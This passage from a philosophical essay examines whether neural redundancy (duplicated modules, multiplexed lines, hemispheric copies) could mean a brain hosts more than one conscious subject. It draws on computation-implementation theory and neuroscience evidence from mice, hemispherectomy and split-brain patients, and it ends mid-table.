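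Spare capacity leads to a different difficulty. In a second method, which von Neumann calls multiplexing, each message travels along a bundle of lines instead of a single line. The bundle counts as carrying a "yes" if enough of its lines are active, so the machine fails only if many lines fail together. If the engineer sets the tolerance at one fifth, a bundle of five lines needs only four to be active. There are five ways to choose those four, and having all five lines active also works. A bundle of a hundred lines with the same tolerance needs eighty, and there are more than 10²⁰ ways to choose them.

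If the creature had one module made from such bundles, vast numbers of overlapping sets of components would each be enough to run A. Counting each set as a subject would bring back Unger's puzzle about the cloud, with lines in place of droplets. But a defender has a better answer here than in the case of three modules. Kanai and Ma hold that a component belongs to a system's present organisation only if it helps to produce the system's present state. When all hundred lines carry the message, they all meet this condition, so it is natural to treat the full bundle as what runs A. The fact that eighty lines would have been enough shows that the module can tolerate damage, not that it is running A many times over.

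### Whole copies and duplicate components

The three-module argument depends on each module running the whole of A. Engineers can instead triple a machine's individual components, and they often have good reason to prefer this. *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability* (Lyons and Vanderkulk, 1962) studies computers that must work for long periods without repair. A module in this study may be a complete computer or something as small as an adder or a logic gate, and its size greatly affects reliability.

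Under their assumptions, an ordinary computer has about a 37% chance of running for as long as its average time to failure. Tripling the entire computer and taking a vote at the end would reduce the chance to about 31%, because voting among three copies lowers reliability when each copy is more likely than not to fail. Dividing the computer into 60 equally reliable modules, tripling each one and voting after every stage would raise the chance to 95%, assuming that the voters never fail.

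Suppose the engineer rebuilds the creature this way, with A divided into 60 stages. Three components carry out each stage, and a voter passes the majority result to the next three. No component runs A from beginning to end. At the level of whole stages, the creature runs A once, even if one component fails. There is one subject before the failure and one after it, so the argument for several subjects does not apply.

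Component-level redundancy may still threaten the strict view, because the votes come between the stages of A and a defender can't treat them as additions outside it. If every vote counts as an extra step, no part of the creature runs exactly A, so nothing in its head is conscious. A defender can avoid this by describing A coarsely enough that three components and their voter count as one way to carry out a single stage. The strict view already needed some coarseness to allow parents and children to run the same algorithm. Alternatively, the defender could include the votes in the conscious algorithm, but losing one component might then end the creature's consciousness.

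There are also intermediate cases. Lyons and Vanderkulk triple the voters as well as the modules, so that a single faulty voter need not disable the machine. Three lanes then run side by side, and after every stage each lane uses the results of all three. Every lane goes through all the stages of A, but none does so independently. Whether this is one run of A or three depends on how much two processes can share before they count as one.

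If evolution favoured reliability, these calculations give a weak reason to expect component-level redundancy in brains. The reason is weak because the formulas assume that components fail independently and are never repaired, whereas a stroke can destroy neighbouring tissue all at once and living tissue can partly recover. Von Neumann warned against mistaking such models for the real nervous system, and said that even plausible explanations of nervous reactions should be taken "with a very large grain of salt".

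For the argument to apply to people, neuroscience would have to show that a human brain carries out more than one complete run of the conscious algorithm at the same time. If two of the creature's modules stayed switched off until the first failed, they wouldn't be running anything, and the creature would have one subject throughout. By Kanai and Ma's standard, an idle backup is not part of a system's present organisation, even if it could take over at any moment.

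How much the brain would have to duplicate to run the conscious algorithm twice depends on what that algorithm is. Aksyuk (2023), in *Consciousness is entailed by compositional learning of new causal structures*, proposes that it is a learning process. When the brain encounters several things at once that it failed to predict, such as redness, loudness, a car and a position on the left, it binds them into a new object. It then binds such objects into a single description of the present moment. If Aksyuk is right, two groups of neurons that both signal redness are duplicate components that feed one process. A second run would require another process that binds objects and completes its own description of the moment. If a patient lost one group and could still see red, that would not be evidence of a second process.

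## When do two brain circuits run the same algorithm?

The argument from redundancy depends on counting the parts of a brain that run the conscious algorithm. Counting them requires knowing when a physical circuit runs an algorithm and when two circuits run the same one. Philosophers have made reasonable progress on the first question. The second is harder, and some computer scientists deny that "the same algorithm" has a precise meaning.

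### When a circuit runs an algorithm

Putnam, who helped found functionalism, later argued that its computational version was empty. He claimed in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every program of a certain simple kind. A rock, for example, is in a slightly different physical state each minute. If we label its states A in odd minutes and B in even minutes, it seems to run a program that alternates between A and B.

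Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, objects that such labels fit only what the rock happened to do. A program also specifies what would happen from other states and with other inputs. On his account, a system implements a program if some mapping from its physical states to the program's states satisfies every rule in the program, including rules that are never used. Suppose a rule takes state S and input I to state S′ and output O. If the system were in any physical state that maps to S and received any input that maps to I, that would have to cause it to enter a state that maps to S′ and produce an output that maps to O.

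This condition is still too easy to meet. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs 0 for every number it receives with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs 0 either way. The two machines give the same output for every input, though they take very different steps. But if the simple machine also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it has enough distinct physical states for some mapping to satisfy all the rules of the prime tester.

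Chalmers solves this by requiring internal structure. In his combinatorial-state automaton, each state is a list of components, and the rules specify how each component depends on the components of the previous state. Each component must correspond to a separate region of the physical system. A circuit runs the program only if it has parts that can vary independently and that affect each other in the ways the rules specify.

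Recordings of activity alone cannot establish that two circuits run the same algorithm. The circuits might fire in matching patterns for a week and still respond differently to an input that neither received during that time. An experimenter would also have to vary the inputs and interfere with the components.

Chalmers admits that his condition may be too strict. Computers with virtual memory store a value wherever there is room, so no fixed region holds it, and a brain might do something similar. The condition is also too loose, because a system could meet it by copying its entire previous state into every component. He thinks this matters little in practice. With three components, such a system would grow by a factor of about 5 × 10⁴⁷ in a hundred steps.

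Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* gives a more ordinary example of a false implementation. A kitchen scale is used with four weights of 1, 2, 4 and 8 grams, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the pan. If someone labels the positions 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 "prime" and the others "not prime", the scale seems to test whether a number is prime. Chalmers's condition doesn't exclude this case, because the weights sit in separate places, but the person who wrote the labels, not the scale, worked out which numbers are prime.

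Mallah therefore limits how much information the physical state behind a component may contain. The state may reveal the earlier values that produced the component's present value only as far as that value itself reveals them. The scale fails because its pointer shows that the number was 13, whereas the answer "prime" leaves six possibilities. The physical state behind one component also must not reveal the present values of the others. Mallah allows some exceptions for components that depend on different aspects of the same parts. For example, if exactly one lamp in a grid is lit, its row and its column can count as separate components, although both depend on all the lamps.

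These restrictions exclude rocks and scales, but they don't limit how much a program may do in one step. Chalmers lets a component depend on the whole previous state in any way, so a single rule could carry out an entire multiplication, and the difference between doubling and repeated addition would disappear.

### Whether "the same algorithm" has a precise meaning

One of the logician Richard Shore's "pie-in-the-sky" problems was to define when two programs express the same algorithm, rather than merely compute the same function. *When are two algorithms the same?* (Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich, 2008) argues that no such definition exists, even for simple programs that run one step at a time without outside interaction.

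One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. In the usual modern version, one divides the larger number by the smaller, then divides the smaller by the remainder, and continues this way until nothing is left over. For 100 and 8, the first division leaves 4 and the second leaves nothing, so the answer is 4. In Euclid's own version, one keeps subtracting the smaller number from the larger until the two are equal, which takes thirteen subtractions for 100 and 8. A child who cannot divide could use the second version but not the first. Yet most mathematicians call both the Euclidean algorithm.

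The difference between the two versions can also disappear on some machines. Suppose a very simple computer represents 100 as a row of a hundred marks. The natural way for it to divide is to subtract repeatedly, so the two versions become the same program.

A series of small changes can also turn one algorithm into another. Blass sorts exam papers alphabetically by splitting them into small stacks, sorting each stack by inserting papers in their proper places, and merging the sorted stacks in pairs. This method would be the standard algorithm mergesort if each stack held one paper, and a different standard algorithm, insertion sort, if one stack held all the papers. Changing the stack size a little at a time leads from mergesort to insertion sort, and few people would say that any single change produced a new algorithm.

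Suppose mergesort were the conscious algorithm. A defender of the exact-algorithm view would have to say either that even a trivial change in stack size produces a different algorithm and so ends the experience, or that the experience ends at some particular stack size that nobody has a reason to choose.

Blass and colleagues conclude that whether two programs count as the same algorithm depends on a person's purpose. A programmer with a small device may count them as different because one uses more memory, while someone with a large computer may ignore this. A mathematician who wants to extend a method to a new problem may care only about its underlying idea. This causes no trouble in computing, but consciousness presumably doesn't depend on anyone's purpose. Percy raised the same objection to letting an observer choose an algorithm's boundary.

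A theorist of consciousness could replace the ordinary notion of "same algorithm" with a precise one, and computer scientists have proposed several. Yanofsky, in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, places them all between the extreme of treating no two programs as the same and the extreme of treating all programs that do the same job as the same. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) adopts a notion close to the strict extreme. It requires two algorithms to have the same states and to behave the same way in every possible situation. Blass and colleagues point out that, by a standard of this kind, merely renaming a program's variables can produce a different algorithm. *On algorithmic equivalence of instruction sequences for computing bit string functions* (2014) proposes a looser relation for a small class of programs. Equivalent programs always compute the same function in the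 same number of steps, but some programs that do so still count as different. The paper presents this relation only as a reasonable approximation of the intuitive idea.

The exact-algorithm view may therefore be meaningful, but its defender must choose one of these relations and explain why experience depends on it rather than on a slightly looser or stricter one. Facts about computation don't seem to explain this, because all the relations are equally well defined.

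Even if we had a definition of sameness, one circuit would still implement many computations at once, as Percy's circuit with two outputs does. In *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, Hemmo and Shenker derive their theorem, a restricted form of Putnam's result, from statistical mechanics. They argue that a system's interaction with its environment doesn't make any one of its computations the preferred one, so a brain's connections to the eyes and muscles can't determine which of its computations is the real one. They hold that theories which appeal to the environment for this purpose are a form of dualism. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, likewise argues that a computer that carries out one computation equally carries out alternative ones.

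Chalmers accepts that most systems implement several programs, but he argues that whether a circuit implements a particular complex program is still a matter of fact, and that very few circuits do. If he is right, two brain circuits can both run the conscious algorithm, whatever else they run. The theorem is a bigger problem for the idea that a conscious system runs only one algorithm, since probably no physical system does that. Chalmers suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with one of the programs it implements, so a computer that ran two suitable programs at once could have two minds.

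### Coarser descriptions and similar algorithms

The most natural reply to the argument from redundancy is that it describes the brain in too much detail. If we describe two neural routes to the same result as "getting the result", there is only one step, so there is no question about which route is conscious. A coarse description can also leave out a spare component or a trivial error.

This reply needs a limit on how coarse the description may become. Chalmers discusses a plausible principle that would support it. Suppose a system runs two programs, each sufficient for its behaviour, and the more detailed one implements the simpler one. According to the principle, the system's mental life comes from the simpler program. But if two programs have the same input-output dependencies and their states have no parts, both implement the same simpler program with those dependencies. If we always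 discard the extra structure, the prime tester ends up with the same mental properties as the machine that outputs 0 without calculating anything.

This would return us to input-output functionalism, which implies that Blockhead has a mind. Chalmers concludes that to avoid this, a functionalist must reject either the principle or programs without structured states. Someone who answers the redundancy argument by using a coarser description must likewise explain why the difference between the two neural routes doesn't matter but the difference between a brain and a lookup table does.

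The reply also has a problem with duplicates. Suppose three memory cells each store the same digit. We can describe them coarsely as one memory that holds whatever digit most of the cells store. But each cell is still a memory, so the coarse description adds a fourth candidate to the other three. The same is true of the creature with three modules. A defender of the reply needs a reason to prefer the coarse description before concluding that the creature has only one experience.

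Another version of the reply keeps the fine detail but accepts a family of similar algorithms. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik distinguishes exact from fuzzy matching. Suppose we are sure that one person is conscious and want to know what else is. We could look for systems that run precisely the computations in that person's body, which is exact matching. In fuzzy matching, we look for general operations such as memory, planning, learning from rewards and broadcasting information, and judge other systems by how many of these they have and to what degree. Tomasik prefers fuzzy matching, which includes many animals.

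Fuzzy matching lets both parents and children be conscious. It also avoids having to explain why only one of two neural routes that do the same work should be conscious. But it adds candidates, because a process that differs from the conscious algorithm in a few steps now qualifies. It may also readmit the combination of person and river.

Tomasik also proposes a way to combine different interpretations of the same system. For a physical system *p*, each interpretation *i* yields a computation *c*(*p*, *i*). If *V* is the moral value of a computation and *w* is the weight of an interpretation, the value of the whole system is

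Σ *V*(*c*(*p*, *i*)) × *w*(*p*, *i*, *c*(*p*, *i*)),

where the sum covers all interpretations and the weights for a given system add up to 1. Simple and reliable interpretations receive more weight. One option is to make the weight proportional to 2⁻ᴷ, where *K* is the length of the shortest program that translates the system's physical states into computational ones. Contrived interpretations, like the one that turns a scale into a prime tester, then count for very little.

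Because the weights add up to 1, a redundant brain doesn't gain value just by fitting several interpretations. But if we apply the formula to each half of the brain separately, each half has its own set of weights, and the total value may double. The formula divides the weight among interpretations of a system but doesn't specify which systems to apply it to. Tomasik can accept this more easily than most computational functionalists because he doesn't think there is a deep fact about which systems are conscious, and he considers the choice partly ethical. Someone who thinks that pain is either present or absent can't determine whether it is present by choosing weights.

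### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel uses a measure called effective information, which might provide a less arbitrary reason to choose one grain over another. It measures how much a system's present state fixes its next state. To calculate it, researchers put the system into each of its possible states equally often and work out how much they can infer about the starting state from the next state.

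Suppose a system has four states. States *a*, *b* and *c* all lead to *a*, and *d* leads to *d*. If all four starting states are equally likely, the next state is *a* with probability 3/4 and *d* with probability 1/4. No chance is involved in the transitions, so the effective information is simply the uncertainty about the next state:

−(3/4) log₂(3/4) − (1/4) log₂(1/4) ≈ 0.81 bits.

If we merge *a*, *b* and *c* into one state, X, then X leads to X and *d* leads to *d*, so the next state determines the starting state. With two equally likely starting states, the effective information is 1 bit. The coarser description has less detail but scores higher on this measure. In a brain, merging the three states would mean treating three ways of reaching the same result as one, as recommended in the coarser-grain reply.

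The improvement depends on how we weight the states, though. X contains three of the four original states, so we could give it a weight of 3/4 instead of 1/2. The coarse description would then also have 0.81 bits. Someone who wants to explain or control the system may have good reason to treat X and *d* as equally likely, like the two positions of a switch. It is less obvious why the system's experience would depend on that choice.

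The measure is also of little help with duplicates. Three unconnected memory cells have eight possible states, and each state leads to itself, so the full description has 3 bits of effective information. A coarse description that gives only the majority digit has 1 bit. Effective information is therefore higher when the cells are kept separate, which is the opposite of what the coarser-grain reply needs. If the cells are instead connected so that all three adopt the majority digit at every step, four of the eight states lead to three 0s and the other four to three 1s. Both descriptions then have 1 bit, so the measure gives no reason to prefer either.

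If one description clearly has the most effective information, that is a reason to use it in explaining what causes what. But we still wouldn't know whether *a*, *b* and *c* would feel the same, which we would need to know to find what Chandaria and colleagues call the critical level. A theorist could add the claim that experience always occurs at the grain with the most effective information, but this would be a new law connecting computation with experience, and the theorist would have to defend it separately.

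### Whether the brain has software at all

A related dispute is whether any coarse description of the brain is good enough to count as its program. In the LessWrong forum post *Is the mind a program?*, EuanMcLean (2024) opposes the claim that a practical computer could reproduce a brain's conscious experience by simulating it at some coarse level. He argues that too many lower-level processes may influence what the brain does. For example, the movement of ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy, depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and heat. He admits that the evidence for each mechanism is weak but thinks it quite likely that at least one of them matters.

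Some replies appeal to redundancy. Rafael Harth suggests that leaving out ATP might change some isolated firings, but that the brain has enough redundancy to compute basically the same functions. Seth Herd, who reports a 23-year career in computational neuroscience, adds that if consciousness required all these interactions, the brain would be so unreliable that people would lose consciousness near a magnet or when their electrolytes were out of balance. Charlie Steiner points out that no laptop fully matches its software description either, since a loose wire can change what it does. EuanMcLean agrees that brains and laptops differ in degree, but expects coarse descriptions of the brain to be worse than people assume.

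Part of the disagreement is about how much a simulation must preserve. Steven Byrnes imagines that a building manager sets the thermostat at 20.1°C instead of 20°C. The change in brain temperature alters the release of a few chemical signals, and the tenant eventually has quite different thoughts, but it is still the tenant's conscious mind. Byrnes thinks computational functionalists usually claim only that a simulation would have the same kind of experience in this sense. EuanMcLean argues against the stronger claim that it would have the same experience.

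In this debate, redundancy helps computational functionalism because if the brain can absorb small disturbances, a description that omits them can still be accurate. But that description is coarse, and several different fine-grained processes may satisfy it. A functionalist can therefore use redundancy to argue that mental software exists and still have trouble showing that only one exact algorithm is conscious.

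### Parts that are never used

On Chalmers's account, whether a circuit runs an algorithm depends partly on how it would respond to inputs that never arrive, so the parts needed for those responses help determine which algorithm it runs even if they stay idle throughout an experience. In 1989 the philosopher Tim Maudlin argued that this is a serious problem for computational theories. As Mallah describes it, Maudlin imagined a computer that handles its actual input in a straightforward way but would need different machinery, which stays inert, to handle any other input. If we cut the connection to the inert machinery, the computer no longer implements the same program. Maudlin found it implausible that cutting the connection could also change the computer's experience.

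*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) raises a similar objection to Chalmers. Tomasik illustrates it with a long computer program that is supposed to be conscious when it runs on a certain input. Since we know the input, we can replace the program's variables with fixed values and delete every branch it won't use. The shortened program performs almost the same operations on that input, but on Chalmers's account it would be a different program and might not be conscious.

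An idle backup doesn't have to raise this difficulty. Suppose one circuit runs the conscious algorithm and another would take over if it failed. Removing the backup doesn't change how the first circuit would respond to any input, so the first circuit still satisfies Chalmers's conditions. This assumes that the conditions apply only to a working circuit. If they also required the right transitions after damage, the backup would be essential. Chalmers leaves room for excluding unusual circumstances, and a defender of the exact-algorithm view has reason to do so. Maudlin's problem does apply to a reserve circuit that handles rare inputs, because without that circuit the brain would respond wrongly to those inputs even if nothing else broke.

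Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025) pose the problem using simulated neurons in *Does neural computation feel like something?*. They simulated a miniature visual system with two input nodes and five cortical neurons. Green light activated both inputs and made all five neurons fire, while red or blue light activated at most one input and made only one cortical neuron fire. They recorded the voltage in every cortical neuron under green light. They then connected each neuron to a simulated voltage clamp, which monitored its voltage and injected current whenever the voltage departed from the recording.

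With the clamp on, all five neurons fired as if the light were green, even when it was red. But when the light really was green, the clamp injected no current because there was nothing to correct. The neurons affected each other just as they would have with the clamp switched off. What had changed was how the network would have responded to a different light, so the researchers call the device a "counterfactual eraser". If consciousness depends on computation, and computation depends on responses to other inputs, then switching on a device that does nothing could alter or abolish an experience. The researchers regard this as a reason to doubt that consciousness arises from computation. (The five neurons merely stand in for whatever computation a functionalist thinks is conscious.)

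They contrast the clamp with a pair of glasses that turn everything green. Someone wearing the glasses will also never respond to red, but their brain's processing stays the same, so a functionalist has no reason to think the experience of green has changed. This suggests that the result depends on where we draw the boundary of the computation.

Mallah uses the boundary to answer a very similar case, in which an external monitor would force a computer back to a fixed sequence if it departed from it. He leaves the monitor out of the computation and treats its actions as inputs. If the clamp in the simulation were treated the same way, each neuron would still follow its usual rule for combining signals from other neurons with injected current, and the current would happen to be zero. Gidon and colleagues anticipate the objection that the clamp is external. They reply that what matters to a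 functionalist is whether the system's organisation has changed, and a red light would show that it has. But that shows a change in the neurons and clamp together, while the organisation of the neurons alone, with the current as an input, is unchanged.

Mallah's answer seems good enough for many computational functionalists, but it is awkward for the exact-algorithm view. A computation with an additional input is strictly a different computation. Mallah says the two are closely related and presumably support the same consciousness, which a defender of one exact algorithm cannot say. Mallah also warns against applying the idea of closely related computations too broadly. Suppose a row of switches happens to display the right answer to a hard calculation, and a person would have reset the switches to the right answer if the question had been different. The right answer would have appeared in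 every case, but the switches haven't calculated anything, and Mallah denies that they are closely related to a system that has.

Mallah appeals to a rival intuition about inert machinery, that the ability to respond differently in different conditions seems important to consciousness. This ability may well depend on parts that are inactive at the moment. Such parts also still obey the laws of physics, even when the forces on them cancel out. This makes it less strange that they should matter, but it doesn't explain why an experience would depend on parts that never influence it.

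Bishop's objection can also be made with a thought experiment in which a person's neurons are replaced one by one with devices that play back the right signals for the actual situation but couldn't respond to any other. The person would never notice a change. If this means that the experience stays the same, then it doesn't depend on how the brain would respond to other inputs. To block the inference from noticing no change to having the same experience, Mallah imagines removing the neurons without replacing them, while by extreme luck the remaining neurons receive exactly the signals that the missing ones would have sent. The remaining neurons behave as before, so the person can never make a mental note of a loss. Yet the few neurons left at the end could not support the original experience. It follows that people can lose part of their experience without being able to notice or report it.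 A patient's report that nothing has changed is therefore weak evidence that the lost tissue contributed nothing to experience.

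## Does the brain hold spare copies of the same process?

When an animal or a patient loses part of the brain but keeps an ability that the part supported, the brain may have had a second copy of the process or some spare capacity, or the remaining tissue may have taken over only after the loss. The argument from redundancy needs complete copies that were already running. Timing helps to tell these cases apart, because a running copy should take over at once, without the delay of learning a replacement.

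### Two sides of a mouse's memory

Some of the best evidence for duplicates comes from the premotor cortex of mice, which prepares movements. In *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) used optogenetics, which switches chosen neurons on or off with light, to silence this area on one side while mice were planning a movement. The activity that drives the planned movement quickly returned. It did not return when they silenced both sides, so after one-sided silencing the information must have come from the other hemisphere. When they cut the corpus callosum, the large bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, each side could still maintain the activity on its own.

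Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, recorded from both sides of the mouse frontal cortex at once to find out how they work together. A mouse used its whiskers to feel whether a pole was in a forward or backward position, then had to remember the answer for 1.7 seconds before licking left or right for water. On each side, about 42% of the recorded pyramidal neurons fired differently on left and right trials. The researchers could usually predict the mouse's choice from either side alone, and the two sides almost always agreed.

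In 135 sessions with 39 mice, the researchers silenced one hemisphere and kept recording from the other. They measured independence as modularity, the fraction of a hemisphere's selectivity that survives while the other hemisphere is silent. Selectivity is the difference between a neuron's firing rates on the two kinds of trial. If silencing reduces that difference from 3 spikes per second to 2.4, the modularity is 0.8.

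The mice varied more than the researchers expected. In some, each hemisphere kept the memory while the other was silenced. In others, silencing the left hemisphere wiped out the memory in the right, but silencing the right hardly affected the left. The remaining mice covered most of the range between these extremes. Before the silencing began, an observer could have read the choice from either hemisphere in both kinds of mouse. But in the lopsided mice, the right hemisphere held the information and could not maintain it alone, so these mice had informational redundancy but no second working memory.

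On average, mice chose correctly on 77.3% of trials in which one hemisphere was silenced, compared with 83.9% of ordinary trials. After the silencing light went off, the memory recovered best when both hemispheres were highly modular. If the undisturbed side had depended on the silenced one, the memory did not recover on either side.

Chen and colleagues wanted to know how two hemispheres could ignore each other's errors and still correct them. They fitted a simple model to trials without any silencing:

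next activity = α × (this side's activity) + β × (the other side's activity).

In the model, β measures how strongly one hemisphere influences the other. It could differ depending on whether the receiving hemisphere's memory was strong or weak, and it turned out to be smaller when the memory was strong. A silenced hemisphere, whose memory is weak, therefore has little effect on a working hemisphere but can be corrected by it. In Stanford's *Reliable short term memory depends on dynamic safety switches in brain networks*, Shaul Druckmann, who worked on both studies, compares this to a person who is easier to persuade about an unfamiliar topic than about their own field.

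The highly modular mice come close to having duplicates that run at the same time. Their hemispheres hold the same choice, and each can maintain it alone. But the hemispheres also correct each other, which makes them more like Lyons and Vanderkulk's three lanes with shared votes than like the creature's three separate modules. Matching choices don't show that the two hemispheres take the same steps.

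A larger problem for the argument is that the duplicated process is so small. It stores one choice between two directions for less than two seconds, and no theory discussed so far implies that this is enough for consciousness. The experiments are evidence that a component is duplicated, but the whole algorithm could still be running only once.

The results show that the number of working copies need not be fixed for a species. When the researchers placed the pole on the mouse's left instead of its right, the right hemisphere tended to become dominant. If this kind of memory were the conscious process, and each self-sufficient copy were a subject, the number of subjects in a mouse could depend on which side the pole was on.

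This kind of redundancy doesn't always develop. Chen and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the same task, and some solved it without becoming robust. The robust ones began as two weakly connected modules, and training changed the connections only within each module. The modules came to reduce each other's influence when their memories were strong, although nobody had programmed them to. This makes it plausible that brains with weakly connected parts develop working copies without a special mechanism.

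### Replacements that take time

Silencing one area and then two is a common test for redundancy, but the results can be hard to interpret. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* describes experiments on two areas of mouse cortex that help control the front legs. The mice could still tell the stimuli apart when either area alone was silenced during a delay, and silencing both at once generally did more harm than silencing one. The researchers could not tell whether the two areas had been doing the same job or whether other areas had quickly compensated.

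Slower recoveries are easier to classify. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, researchers used light to suppress a region on one side of the brain that directs the eyes towards the opposite side. This severely impaired the movement on the first day, but the mice regained it over the following days while the suppression continued. By then, the matching region in the other hemisphere had begun to encode movements in that direction. If that region had been running a full copy from the start, the mice should have had much less trouble on the first day.

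*Optogenetically stimulating intact rat corticospinal tract post-stroke restores motor control* describes a similar case, in which a group of rats regained the ability to grasp after a stroke, following training and a treatment meant to encourage nerve growth. Fibres from the uninjured side of the brain had taken a new route to the affected limb. When the researchers used light to silence the neurons these fibres came from, the rats lost much of their recovered grasping ability. The same light had no effect on grasping in rats that had undergone a sham operation.

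The result in the sham group is not decisive on its own, because if healthy rats had two working copies of the grasping process, silencing one might also have made no difference. The anatomy suggests a replacement, since the fibres had to be rerouted before they could do the job. This capacity doesn't support the argument from redundancy, because a brain that could build a second copy after an injury doesn't have an extra subject beforehand.

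### Life with one hemisphere

Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect an entire hemisphere to stop severe epilepsy, often in childhood. A person can be conscious afterwards. But a child's remaining hemisphere has years to develop differently, so consciousness after childhood surgery doesn't prove that an ordinary brain contains two complete copies of whatever consciousness requires.

Kliemann, Adolphs and colleagues (2021), in *Reorganization of the Social Brain*, studied how people with only one intact hemisphere understand emotions and other people. In most people this depends on regions along the brain's midline and on matching regions in both hemispheres, such as the areas where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Someone with one hemisphere has only half of each pair. As their title indicates, Kliemann and colleagues treat these brains as reorganised, and reorganisation after surgery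 isn't evidence that the brain held a finished copy of the process beforehand.

This explanation is less likely, though still possible, when someone loses a hemisphere in adulthood. In *Resting-State Brain-Networks After Near-Complete Hemispherectomy in Adulthood*, Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022) examined a middle-aged man who had lost the use of one hemisphere after a massive stroke and was functioning well six years later. They scanned him at rest and measured how closely activity in different regions rose and fell together. In his remaining hemisphere, all seven networks they examined were more strongly linked to other networks than in 20 healthy people. The hemisphere was therefore not just doing what a healthy one does. Because the study compared one patient with other people, it is hard to know how much of the difference arose after the stroke or whether it helped him.

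Even an immediate and perfect recovery would not prove that there had been two runs, because each hemisphere might be able to support consciousness alone while the two normally share a single process. Suppose two clerks multiply 13 by 12 together, with one doubling the numbers and the other adding up the results. Either clerk could do both jobs if the other went home, but when they work together they do the calculation only once.

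In a hemispherotomy, surgeons disconnect a damaged hemisphere but leave it in the skull with its blood supply. This comes closer to testing whether two processes can continue side by side. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues concluded from brain scans that the isolated hemisphere has a lower level of consciousness (*Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization*, 2020). Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues reported that the isolated hemisphere keeps activity in the default-mode network, a group of regions that tend to be active when a person's mind wanders (*Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, June 2026).

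The isolated hemisphere cannot report whether it has experiences, because it has lost normal control of speech and movement. Activity in one network is some evidence that its organisation has survived, but the hemisphere may be running only a fragment of the conscious algorithm. If it is conscious, there are two subjects in one skull after the operation. Whether there were two before would still depend on whether the connected hemispheres had shared one process.

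### Neurons lost with age

Ageing might remove brain cells much more gradually than surgery does. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, Pakkenberg and Gundersen estimated the number of neurons in the neocortex, the outer sheet that makes up most of the human cortex, in 94 Danes aged 18 to 93. They used stereology, a way of estimating total cell numbers from tissue samples. Women averaged about 19 billion neurons and men about 23 billion, and individuals ranged from 14.7 billion to 32 billion.

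*The uniqueness of the human brain* cites a finding that about 10% of these neurons disappear with age, but also two other studies that found no reduction. In a brain with 21 billion of them, a 10% loss would be about 2 billion neurons, or nearly 80,000 a day if spread evenly over the 75 years from age 18 to 93. *Regional and Gender Study of Neuronal Density in Brain during Aging* puts estimates of the loss from the 1950s onwards at 10% to 60%, depending on the method and the type of neuron. It notes that early researchers measured density in flat sections of tissue, which can be misleading because density rises when tissue shrinks, even if no cells die.

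Such counts are also limited in what they can show about individuals, because Pakkenberg and Gundersen compared different people at different ages. If the older people in their sample had always had fewer neurons, the difference would look like a loss. Since the largest count is more than twice the smallest, a modest difference between generations would be easy to mistake for an effect of ageing.

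If the 10% figure is roughly right, it is evidence of spare capacity, since people stay conscious as scattered neurons die, although their memory or speed may decline. It is not evidence of complete duplicates. The person with 32 billion neurons has more than twice as many as the person with 14.7 billion, but that is no reason to think the first has two minds.

Scattered neuron death does affect how finely the conscious algorithm can be divided into steps. If each neuron's activity were a separate step, each death would produce a new algorithm, and a theory that allowed only one conscious algorithm would imply that a person loses consciousness after the first death. A defender of the exact-algorithm view can avoid this by saying that a large group of neurons carries out each step, much as a bundle of lines carries each signal in von Neumann's multiplexing.

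### Whether a split brain has two minds

Split-brain patients are the most famous candidates for having two minds. Surgeons cut the corpus callosum to control these patients' epilepsy, leaving two hemispheres that can each receive sensations and control movements. Each hemisphere receives input mainly from the opposite half of the visual field and controls mainly the opposite hand. In most people, the left hemisphere controls speech.

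*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a classic demonstration. An experimenter shows the word "hot" on a patient's left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog" but draws a fire with the left hand, and never combines the two words into the idea of a hot dog.

In another experiment, the experimenters flashed a digit in a patient's left visual field, so that it did not reach his speaking hemisphere. The patient guessed aloud, and his left hand pointed up or down to signal a higher or lower number until he named the right one. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020) points out that a single person who knew the digit but had trouble saying it might also benefit from this guessing game, even though it looks like two people working together.

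Their review brought together researchers with different views of these patients. They define split consciousness as each hemisphere housing an independent conscious agent with its own first-person perspective. They agree that most patients cannot compare the shapes of two objects when one appears on each side. Yet wherever something appears in the visual field, patients can accurately report that it appeared and where, both in speech and with either hand. They can also tell whether two tilted lines on opposite sides would meet if extended.

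De Haan and colleagues discuss three mechanisms that might explain this remaining unity, and more than one could be involved. Information may cross through deeper connections the surgeons did not cut. Each hemisphere may have some control over the arm on its own side. Or one hemisphere may cue the other through tiny eye or face movements, perhaps after years of practice. They conclude that the evidence doesn't settle whether a split-brain patient has one consciousness or two, and that the answer may lie somewhere in between.

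The disagreement has continued. Pinto, Villa and colleagues (2023), in *Visual integration across fixation*, argue that automatic processes are split but conscious ones remain unified. At the Cognitive Neuroscience Society's symposium *Network Integrity and Disconnection Syndromes* in March 2026, de Haan described two patients with a complete cut who recognised objects throughout the visual field well above chance. It made no difference whether they answered in speech or with either hand, even when they were confident of their answers. He thinks the operation splits perception but does not necessarily create two conscious agents. Michael Miller, who worked with Bekir, presented results from a new group of German patients in support of a divided mind.

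Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with one, BT, whose surgeon had left about a centimetre of the splenium, its rearmost part. In one test, an experimenter touched a patient's finger and the patient had to indicate the same place, using either the same hand or the other one.

| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
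|---|---|---|---|
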